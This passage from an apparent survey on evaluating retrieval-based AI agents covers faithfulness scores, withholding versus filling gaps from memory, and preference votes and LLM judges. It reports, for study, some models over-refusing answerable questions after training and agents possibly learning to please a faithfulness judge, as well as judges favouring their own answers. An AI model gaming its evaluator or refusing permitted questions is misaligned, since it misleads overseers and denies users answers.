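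Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 with a small additional reward for faithful reasoning. Across seven sets of questions, average faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same model gave the reward and measured faithfulness, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning to write reasoning that this model scores highly, even if it is no more faithful. The model had agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but that check came before the retraining, so it doesn't rule out this possibility. When they gave the full reward from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766, but accuracy rose only to 43.3%.

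The same comparison can locate errors in systems where several agents pass notes to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's sentences against the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 70.8% of the sampled sentences from the agent that writes research notes had a mistake (including missing or incomplete citations), compared with 30.9% of those from the orchestrator, which assembles the final report. But they traced 84.7% of the final report's errors to the orchestrator, so fixing the agent with the highest error rate would have left most of those errors in place. An LLM judge made these decisions, and its labels matched people's for 76% of 50 sentences.

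### The cost of contracts

The main objection to contracts is the work they take. Someone who knows the database has to decide, for each question, which records matter and who may see them. Drafting contracts from logged runs reduces this work, but a draft covers only what the agent did in those runs. If the agent never opened Cedar's file, the draft won't require it. The framework calls for many representative runs and relies on the reviewer to add what is missing, so the contract's quality depends on the reviewer.

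A contract can also penalise a good search. If an annual summary lists every dam's latest rating, an agent that opens the summary instead of D1, D3 and D4 has all the evidence it needs, but would fail a contract that names those three records. Contracts should therefore describe the evidence ("the latest rating of every dam") and accept any record that contains it. A reviewer should also look at correct answers with low trace scores, since some will have come from valid searches that nobody anticipated.

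Fixed rules are cheaper. Gupta and colleagues wrote rules that check whether the retrieved evidence contains the expected facts and whether the answer includes any value from a forbidden list. Under these rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 0.90 for faithfulness when it could use every tool and 0.835 when it had only documents. Gupta and colleagues call the score a proxy because it doesn't assess every statement. Alder's construction date, for example, would pass unless "1962" was on the forbidden list. The rules can also fail to recognize a valid refusal if its wording is unexpected. After the test, Gupta and colleagues corrected their rules for scoring correctness and rescored two of Gemini's answers, which raised its accuracy on the 80 main questions from 83.75% to 86.25%.

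A team could instead give the trace to an LLM judge. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests LLM judges of agents' tool calls, found that their accuracy on hard tasks levelled off at 77% to 82% regardless of model size when they had no correct answer to compare with. Structured grading criteria raised the judges' agreement with the correct verdicts by up to 6.5 points, so even a rough contract may help a judge.

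For the dam register, a program can check every trace for forbidden records and for records the agent cited but never opened. Full contracts make sense for the few questions where a wrong "no" could be dangerous, such as whether any dam above a town has a poor rating.

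## Questions the database answers only in part

Suppose a user asks for Alder's latest rating, the inspector's notes on its left abutment, and its year of construction. The register contains the first two but not the third. An agent can fill the gap from memory ("Alder dates from 1962"), say that the register doesn't list the year, or withhold too much by replying that it can't answer the question.

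Faithfulness doesn't penalise an agent that withholds everything. Completeness has the opposite fault. If the reference answer includes the year, the agent gains by supplying 1962 from memory. Gaps therefore need two rates of their own:

unsupported-claim rate = uncovered parts on which the agent makes a claim / all uncovered parts

unnecessary-withholding rate = covered parts that the agent leaves unanswered / all covered parts

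Lower is better for both measures. An agent that never withholds has an unnecessary-withholding rate of 0% but may make a claim on every uncovered part. An agent that always withholds makes no claims on uncovered parts, but it also withholds on every part the database covers.

Merging the rates into one accuracy figure can hide this. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, with 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions in each run. In one run, a system strictly instructed to refuse when evidence was lacking refused all 10 unanswerable questions, but also 18 answerable ones. It chose correctly between answering and refusing on 82 of the 100 questions, while a system that answered everything would have done so on 90.

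*MARO* attributes about half of the 18 wrong refusals to the strict instruction, because in 8 of them the search had returned at least one relevant passage. But it had returned all the relevant passages in only 1 of those 8, so in the other 7 the system may have lacked part of the evidence.

### Training models to withhold

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the game Minecraft, using a copy of its wiki from March 2025. The copy contained answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concerned additions to the game that appeared only on later pages. After training to withhold answers, a small Qwen model declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The two other models trained to withhold answers also improved on one rate but got worse on the other. *Abstain-R1* (2026)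 describes a similar effect during training. When the model was not penalized for declining answerable questions, it declined far more of them, and adding a penalty reduced this.

Some answers that look like withholding are unsupported claims. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so it would provide 0. The item exists and provides 4 points, but the old wiki predates it. Thakur and colleagues call this *premise denial* and don't count it as correct. For the dam register, "The register has no entry for Elm Dam" may be right, while "There is no Elm Dam" goes beyond the records.

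### Sufficient context

To calculate either rate, someone has to decide which questions the records cover. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text *sufficient* if it supports some plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Unlike the attribution test, which checks whether the records support a particular claim, this test checks whether they support any answer to the question. It needs no reference answer, and text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts.

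Text that is relevant to a question often doesn't contain enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining what causes the error is relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

Even with insufficient text, the leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against withholding an answer whenever the text is insufficient. They measure *coverage*, the share of questions a system answers, and *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct. Using both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to withhold an answer raised selective accuracy by up to 10%. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) similarly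 calls for a model to withhold only when neither the text nor its memory is reliable. Under either approach, a correct "1962" counts as a success, but an agent that reports what a register contains needs a stricter rule, because the register doesn't support that date.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether retrieval makes models withhold less, but their figures cover different kinds of questions. Thakur and colleagues' figures cover only unanswerable questions, and show that retrieval raised correct withholding from 17.1% to 56.4% on average. In Joren and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. These figures include questions that the retrieved text had made answerable, where declining less often is an improvement. Some of the decline in withholding was harmful, though.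 Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text, although the questions with insufficient text may also have been harder.

Further searching can undo some of the benefit. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct withholding fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined at first to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

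Google's agent system checks whether it has found enough information to answer a question and uses the result to direct further searches. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor asking about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the checker identifies what is missing and the system searches for "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a benchmark of 824 questions, but this doesn't show how often it declines to answer when the records don't contain the answer.

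### Predicting whether an answer is faithful

A sufficiency check can pass even though the answer that follows is unfaithful. D1 is sufficient for a question about what the inspector wrote, but the agent still turned "may be needed" into "needs repair". Filice and colleagues therefore ask a system to return each answer with a yes-or-no prediction of whether the retrieved passages support it. They score the answer and prediction together:

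precision = faithful answers predicted to be faithful / all answers predicted to be faithful

recall = faithful answers predicted to be faithful / all questions for which the passages support an answer

Suppose the retrieved records support an answer to 80 of 100 questions about dams, and the agent answers 60 of those 80 faithfully. It predicts that 60 of its 100 answers are faithful, and 54 of those 60 are. Precision is 54/60, or 0.90, and recall is 54/80, or 0.68. Recall is lower because the agent failed to identify 6 of its faithful answers and gave no faithful answer to 20 answerable questions. An agent that withholds every answer has a recall of zero.

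Filice and colleagues tested six open models on three sets of short factual questions. Checking the finished answer against the passages worked better than asking the model beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.5 when checking afterward and 68.3 when asking beforehand. For Falcon 3 10B, the difference was only 0.2 points.

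Qwen scored 71.8 when the prompt simply told it to reply "I don't know" whenever the passages lacked the answer. The separate check scored 72.5, but with the threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves, so its 0.7-point advantage may not be real. The check is still useful where mistakes could do serious harm, because a team can raise its threshold, which it can't do with an instruction.

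### A pilot that scores each part

Joren and colleagues' label covers the whole question, so retrieved records that answer only two parts of the question about Alder would count as insufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a small pilot study, scores each part separately.

The study has five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. For each scenario, Mohammadi wrote six sets of reference material: one for each part alone, one for the first two parts, one for the first and third, and one for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the material covers 50 question parts and leaves 40 uncovered. Some of the material could lead a model to a wrong inference. In one case, it mentions payment of a health surcharge and states that dependants have the same entitlement to public healthcare as the main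 visa holder, but doesn't explain what the surcharge buys. A model may then conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

An LLM judge gives each part a verdict:

| Is the part covered? | What the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers from the material only | Correct answer |
| Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim | Added claim |
| Yes | Doesn't answer | Unnecessary withholding |
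| No | Makes no claim | Correct withholding |
| No | Makes a claim | Unsupported claim |

Refusals on safety or policy grounds get a separate verdict, and the rates below exclude them. A claim that the database doesn't support counts as unsupported even if it is true or follows "I don't know, but".

When an agent says nothing about a part of the question that the database doesn't cover, its silence counts as correct withholding. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, instead treats silent withholding as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Giving it full credit raised one model's score by 24.1 points. If an agent silently skips one part of a three-part question, the user can't tell whether the database lacks the answer or the agent failed to look for it, so silent omissions should be counted separately.

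Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on each case, first with no instruction to stay within the material. A second version of the prompt added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instruction |
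|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (uncovered parts) | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Added claims (covered parts) | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Unnecessary withholding (covered parts) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct answer or correct withholding (all parts) | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

The first figures show these models' default behavior, not an inability to withhold, since one sentence of instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling. With that sentence, however, Llama also withheld 7% of the parts it should have answered. Haiku's 0% comes from five answers to each of 40 uncovered parts, so its true rate could still be 2% or somewhat higher.

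With the instruction, most of the remaining errors were overstatements like C3. For example, a model answered with a flat "no" where the material read "many job sites prohibit bots". Another answer dropped the "most" from "most programmes require 6.5" and gave 6.5 as a requirement.

### Ragas and a second judge

Mohammadi also ran the Ragas faithfulness score on 20 hand-labelled answers from earlier runs. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had found free of unsupported claims, and no threshold separated those five from the rest. Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Treating every score below 1 as a failure therefore flagged every answer, which matched the hand labels on 15 of 20. The pilot's own judge matched the hand labels on 19.

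A team that uses such a score should remove statements about missing information first and check them separately against the whole database.

Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers:

| Answers | Correct, Haiku judging | Correct, Sonnet judging | Added claims, Haiku judging | Added claims, Sonnet judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 54% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
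| Llama, no instruction | 44% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Haiku, instruction | 99% | 90% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama, instruction | 87% | 81% | 8% | 19% |

Without the instruction, Haiku scored 10 points higher than Llama when Haiku was the judge (95% interval: 1 to 19 points). When Sonnet was the judge, Haiku scored 2 points lower, but the interval ran from 11 points lower to 8 points higher, so the models were indistinguishable. With the instruction, Haiku led by 12 points when Haiku was the judge and by 9 when Sonnet was.

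The added claims caused much of this disagreement. Sonnet found more of them than Haiku did in both models' answers, which suggests that Haiku was a lenient judge. But the increase was larger for Haiku's own answers, which self-preference would also explain. The human labels don't show which judge was right. On 30 parts from the answers written with the instruction, Mohammadi's labels matched Haiku's verdicts on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. On rereading, Mohammadi found errors in both the judges' verdicts and the hand labels.

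The pilot is too small to rank models. One person wrote the cases, the rubric and the hand labels, and both judges come from Anthropic. Mohammadi computes the intervals by resampling the 30 cases, but these come from only five scenarios and share much of their text, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The models also received all the material directly, so the study doesn't show how an agent behaves when it has to search for the records.

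### A measure that rewarded refusing too often

In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe software tools that help language model agents plan the insertion of genes into a genome. They first evaluated their conversational system with a measure that gave credit for never answering without evidence from the tools or its document collection. They later found that this measure rewarded withholding answers too much, because it counted an answer to a general question as if it were an invented result. Under such a measure, a dam agent would lose marks for explaining what an abutment is, even if it said that the explanation didn't come from the register.

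The *false-grounding rate*, which replaced an earlier measure, counts ungrounded facts that the system presents as its own results. General knowledge doesn't count if the system labels it as such. The rate was zero, but the comparison had only six queries, three of them about an invented enzyme.

The new measure stops penalising useful general answers, but it still gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. Another test by Ali and colleagues shows why a second measure is needed. When three models had the tools, none of them invented any of the figures required for 40 planning tasks. Two of the models resolved 84% and 81% of the required fields through a tool call, but the third, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, resolved 27%.

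The pilot and PEN-STACK would also differ in how they score answers that add outside knowledge. The pilot would count "The register gives no year, but I recall 1962" as an unsupported claim, but the answer would not count toward PEN-STACK's false-grounding rate if the agent clearly labels the date as outside knowledge. Counting labelled additions separately is fairer than treating them like unlabelled ones. A team that wants no outside information can set the limit on labelled additions to zero.

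### When records and memory disagree

A database can also cover a question but have the wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions with missing and misleading evidence. One misleading passage gave the singer Tami Lynn's name as "Anne Archer". When told to withhold an answer if the text lacked enough information, the models answered at most 3% of questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. They repeated the planted error in 63% of their answers to the misleading versions.

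Setiawan then compared each answer with the model's answer from memory, and withheld it if the two conflicted. This lowered the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers to questions with good evidence. The check is especially risky for an agent that reports from a database, because it would withhold a newly updated record whenever the model's answer from memory was the old value.

Setiawan counts every answer based on a misleading passage as a failure. But if D1 wrongly gave Alder a poor rating, the answer "According to the register, Alder received a poor rating" would still be supported. A test that edits records to see whether answers change to match would count it as a success. An agent with no other source can't detect the error, so an evaluator has to decide in advance whether the agent's job is to report the records or to check them against outside knowledge.

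How often a model follows its memory also depends on the test. In one study, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time, while in another they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. The first study swapped names in existing passages, and the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap to this difference in the quality of the evidence.

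Outdated records can mislead an agent even when it also has the current ones. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) includes 74 questions for which a model always received both an old value and its replacement. The model answered 19 correctly with 64 tokens of retrieved text but only 9 with 512. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites a similar finding for document collections that mix old and current versions of the same fact.

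For the dam register, an evaluator could use these rules:

| What the register contains | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| No construction year for Alder | Says that the register gives no year | Gives 1962 as if it came from the register |
| A fair rating from 2024 and a satisfactory one from 2021 | Gives the 2024 rating as the latest, with its date | Gives the 2021 rating as current |
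| Two different ratings for the same inspection | Reports both and points out the conflict | Chooses one without explanation |
| A rating that looks wrong | Reports it as the register's entry and adds a warning | Silently replaces it with a remembered rating |

Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the two ratings for one inspection would count as insufficient, so an agent could be right to withhold an answer. Reporting both ratings is more useful, because the user can then ask the inspector which is correct.

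An agent that casts doubt on every record would flag every incorrect one, so the test set should also include unusual but correct entries, such as a dam whose condition rating went from poor to satisfactory after repairs. The team should count how often the agent questions these entries without good reason.

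## What people prefer when they compare two answers

The measures so far compare an answer with records, whereas a *preference vote* compares it with another answer. A person asks a question, sees two answers without knowing which agent wrote which, and chooses the better one. Votes are easy to collect because nobody has to write a reference answer or split answers into claims. Developers use votes to rank and train models, so agents tend to learn whatever voters reward. If voters rewarded support, a team could skip much of the work of checking claims. The evidence suggests that they do, but sometimes hardly more than they reward citations that support nothing.

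### Turning votes into scores

The usual method is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent a score and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 0.5 means that the higher-scoring agent wins 62% of the time, and a lead of 1.0 means 73%. Software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Not every pair of agents has to be compared directly. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, the model predicts that A would beat C 73% of the time.

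Votes may also depend on features of the answers, such as their length. Researchers estimate these effects by adding them to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + a × (A's extra length) + b × (A's extra citations) + …

Suppose two agents answer questions about dams, and one writes shorter answers with fewer citations. This brief agent's score is 0.3 higher than the other's, a is 0.3 and b is 0.2. On one question, the other agent's answer is one unit longer and has one more unit of citations. The log-odds that the brief agent wins are 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is a 45% chance. If the two answers had the same length and number of citations, the brief agent would have a 57% chance.

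The length-adjusted figure is fairer if the longer answer's extra text is padding, because the adjustment removes a bias. But if the extra text gives Cedar's poor rating, which the brief answer left out, the unadjusted figure is fairer because the adjustment hides a real advantage.

### Votes from the public

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, applied this model to votes from a public website where people compare language models that search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. The table shows the weights they estimated, and what each weight implies when one of two otherwise equal answers has one unit more of the feature. (The units are normalised differences between the two answers, not single words or citations.)

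| Feature | Weight | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, simple factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | not significant | |

The last three rows come from about 800 conversations, because checking citations is expensive. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page cited for it.

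Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones were. Voters apparently didn't penalize contradicting citations either, although the analysis could easily have missed a penalty if these were rare. When Miroyan and colleagues looked at examples of irrelevant citations, they found claims that subtly departed from the cited page as well as pages that were only loosely related. A citation to D1 for a claim like "Alder's seepage needs repair" could be classed as irrelevant.

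Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. They didn't test whether adding irrelevant citations to an answer won it more votes. Longer answers also tend to have more citations of every kind, so unless the model holds length constant, each citation weight may partly reflect the effect of length. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reanalysed 1,534 of the comparisons, all with news citations in both answers, and put length and number of citations into the same model. Length still mattered, but the number of citations no longer had a significant effect, perhaps partly because the sample was smaller. The quality of the cited news outlets had no significant effect either, so these voters don't seem to have been judging the sources closely.

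In a more direct test, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same site with its web search turned off. It lost to the searching models by 90 votes to 126, with 99 ties. So voters noticed a difference, but the model still won 42% of the decided votes even though it retrieved nothing and would therefore score zero for strict support.

### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and recruited 102 researchers for its first phase. Both models receive the same 30 passages from papers. They must write in plain text because bold type and bullet points can sway voters.

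*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, plus 169 from ResearchQA, a set of questions drawn from survey articles. In both datasets, voters had access to the cited sources.

Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured as entropy:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites D1 four times has a variety of 0. One that cites D1, D2, D3 and D4 once each has a variety of 2, as does one that cites each twice.

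The researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of citations was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. On ResearchQA, the chance was 11.7 points higher for variety and 6.5 points lower for number. ResearchQA's voters also marked answers down by 10.1 points when their in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

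The SciArena effects are small, and the 95% interval for variety (0.1 to 3.5 points) barely excludes zero. The ResearchQA effects are larger but harder to trust, because all 169 comparisons are between the same two models and the analysis doesn't include a separate score for each model. If one model wrote better answers and also cited more varied sources, the analysis would wrongly attribute some of the preference for its answers to variety.

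### Why the two groups of voters differ

The public seemed to want more citations, while the researchers seemed to want fewer. Part of this contradiction comes from the statistics. Hou and colleagues hold the variety of sources constant, so in their model "more citations" mostly means citing the same sources again. The weight from Search Arena covers all extra citations, including those to new sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because on SciArena an answer one standard deviation higher in both variety of sources and number of citations would still lose about 1.7 points. Hou and colleagues also control for length, which may remove another part of the effect that citations had with the public.

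The number of citations also means different things on the two sites. When both models work from the same 30 passages, more citations don't indicate a more thorough search. On Search Arena, each system does its own searching, so a user may reasonably take more sources as a sign of more work. One Search Arena model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it retrieved a large amount of web text and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount.

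The effect of citations may also depend on who votes. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a weaker effect on SciArena's expert voters than on Search Arena's voters, and that the experts preferred correctly attributed citations. However, *OmniScientist* (2025), which analyses votes on scientific questions from another platform, found that answers with more citations consistently did better. In one literature review, the number had an "almost decisive effect". A person who asks for a literature review wants a long list of sources, but only about 5% of the questions on SciArena asked for papers on a topic. The kind of question may therefore explain as much of the difference as the kind of voter.

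None of these results can be generalized to users of a dam register. A team that collects its own votes can find out what its users reward by adding the number of supported claims and the number of unsupported claims in each answer to the model as separate features. If both features get similar positive weights, its users are rewarding the amount of information, whether or not the records support it.

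### Four LLM judges in place of voters

Many teams replace voters with an LLM judge. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Unlike the researchers who voted, the models couldn't open the cited sources. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points, with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. "New content" is material that the other answer doesn't have. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

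| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length | New content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four models gave more weight to variety and new content than the researchers did, but they differed on the other features. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, penalised extra citations heavily and was unaffected by length, while the three general models favoured longer answers. An agent that cites D1 after every sentence would therefore do badly with Skywork as the judge but not with Gemma. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to ignore length, changed few of their decisions.

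People's preferences also varied between the two datasets. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' preferences in SciArena, but in ResearchQA it was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning, a larger difference than for any of the LLM judges. The ResearchQA voters also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, but such mismatches had no significant effect on the choices of any of the four judges.

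Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years lowered every judge's preference more than future years did, although the future years were obviously impossible. Attaching each title to another paper's web address lowered the preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the change was significant for just two judges. A reader who clicks on a citation would find a wrong address much more serious than a wrong year.

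The best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the human voter 65.1% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. This makes o3 a poor substitute for human votes, although some of the disagreement must come from the voters, since people also disagree with one another.

### Usefulness and support in four search engines

The tension between how well an answer is supported and how much people like it predates these voting sites. When Liu and colleagues audited four search engines in early 2023, annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5 before checking its citations. The annotators rated each answer on its own rather than voting between two.

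| Search engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

Annotators rated YouChat's answers the most fluent and useful, although its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. Bing Chat ranked first for citation precision and last for usefulness. Across the four engines' average scores, usefulness has a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision, about −0.5 with citation recall, and +0.93 with fluency.

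Each of these correlations has four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. The correlations also compare engines, not individual answers, so they don't show that a person choosing between two answers to one question would pick the one with worse citations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Copied text nearly always matches its source page, which raises precision, but it may not answer the question. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use and deserved its low rating.

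### The case for votes

Bing Chat's answer shows that votes can catch failures that faithfulness scores miss. Every sentence in an answer can match the records even though the answer misses the point of the question. Completeness and relevance scores catch some of these failures, but they depend on a reference answer or on a model's prediction of what the user wanted. Miroyan and colleagues argue that the person who wrote a question should judge its answers, since nobody else knows the intent behind it. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but some probably comes from information that only the user had.

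Votes can also reflect whether a source is suitable. On Search Arena, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information to one based on Wikipedia. Both answers would get the same faithfulness score if each matched its source.

Votes can distinguish between models that score about the same on a factual test. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the models 500 short factual questions, and each model answered between 89% and 93% of them correctly. Their win rates on Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The model with the lowest win rate, a small version of GPT-4o, was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest. Voters saw differences that the factual questions didn't measure, even if some were only in length and style.

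Some direct evidence also suggests that votes follow correctness. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, studied ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. They showed people pairs of answers along with what the user had meant. People judged the two answers equally good in 39 of the 96 pairs. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer that an LLM judge with access to the reference answer had scored as more correct. The 95% interval is 59% to 82%, so the agreement is better than chance but far from complete.

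This result is encouraging, but it is about correctness. An answer that gives Alder's construction year from memory would do well with both the voters and the judge. The people in this study also knew what the user had meant, which made it easier to spot an answer to the wrong question. A vote is therefore good evidence about what a user wanted and whether the answer provided it, but weak evidence about where the information came from, which most users cannot see.

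### Two agents that swap places

Suppose a team compares two agents on 200 questions about dams. One agent writes short answers, and the other writes long ones with more background and citations. For each question, the user votes for one of the two answers, and an engineer then checks whether the register supports every claim in each.

| Answers with full support | Questions | Votes for long answer | Votes for short answer |
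|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| Only the short one | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Only the long one | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **200** | **120** | **80** |

The long-answer agent wins the vote by 120 to 80. But only 110 of its answers (55%) are fully supported, compared with 170 (85%) for the short-answer agent, so ranking the agents by support reverses their order.

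The rows of the table are more useful than the two overall rankings because they show which votes went to supported answers. When only the short answer had full support, users still chose the long one 40 times out of 70, so they either didn't see the difference or didn't mind it. When both answers had full support, they chose the long one 62 times out of 100, so their preference for fuller answers doesn't depend on unsupported claims. The team should keep the long-answer agent's style and improve the support for its claims.

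### Using votes and faithfulness together

The simplest approach is to publish both results separately. Readers can then see, for example, that one agent wins 60% of votes and gives fully supported answers 55% of the time, and decide which matters more. But someone still has to choose an agent, and without an agreed rule they may be tempted to use whichever figure favours the agent they already like. Averaging the two figures doesn't solve this, because a popular style can then make up for invented claims.

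Requiring a minimum level of support avoids that trade. An answer that meets the minimum beats one that doesn't, votes decide between two answers that meet it, and neither answer wins if both fall short. Under this rule, the short-answer agent wins 38 + 70 = 108 of the 200 questions, the long-answer agent wins 62 + 10 = 72, and 20 have no winner. (FACTS Grounding filters in the opposite order, failing unhelpful answers before it scores support.) A team can also apply this rule to votes before training an agent on them. Otherwise, the 50 votes for long answers without full support would train the agent to write such answers.

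A minimum depends heavily on the verifier. Suppose the team uses a verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims, instead of an engineer, and an answer passes only if all its claims do. If the errors are independent, a fully supported answer with three claims passes 73% of the time, but one with eight claims passes only 43% of the time. The rule would then penalize long answers even if the agent made no mistakes. Having a person check rejected claims before an answer loses would fix most of this. A lower minimum, such as 90% of claims, would help less, because an answer with eight claims would still need all eight to pass.

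A third approach keeps the vote but asks which answer is better supported. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guide-RAG*, compared several collections of documents as sources for answers about long COVID. They gave GPT-4o two answers at a time, together with the text retrieved for each, and asked which one its own text supported better, with instructions that required strict support. GPT-4o also voted separately on relevance and comprehensiveness, without seeing the retrieved text, and then on all three qualities together.

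In DiGiacomo and colleagues' comparison, the winner depended on the criterion. Against answers based on a clinical guideline's 110 references, answers based on the guideline alone had a win rate of 57.5% for faithfulness but 45% for comprehensiveness. A single overall vote would have mixed these results together. There were only 20 questions, so 57.5% means three more wins than losses. Even the best overall win rate, 65%, is equivalent to 13 wins and 7 losses, and two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The study also didn't compare the judge's votes with human ones.

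Judging each answer only against its own retrieved text can also miss bad advice that the text supports. One answer about long COVID, based on the medical index PubMed, recommended exercise training and cited a review that had extrapolated from other diseases. Specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make long COVID worse. If the review did recommend exercise, the answer was faithful to it, and judges voting on support alone would have no reason to mark it down. For the dam register, the judge should see every relevant record, not only those that each agent found.

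A vote on support is most useful when a team is choosing between two versions of an agent that both score close to the maximum, because a direct comparison may reveal differences that a rating scale misses. The vote needs a definition of "better supported", though. An answer with one unsupported claim out of two has fewer errors than an answer with two out of twenty, but a much lower share of supported claims, and the instructions in Guide-RAG don't settle which should win. A vote also can't show whether either answer is good enough to use, since one may win even if both tell the engineer that Alder's seepage needs repair.

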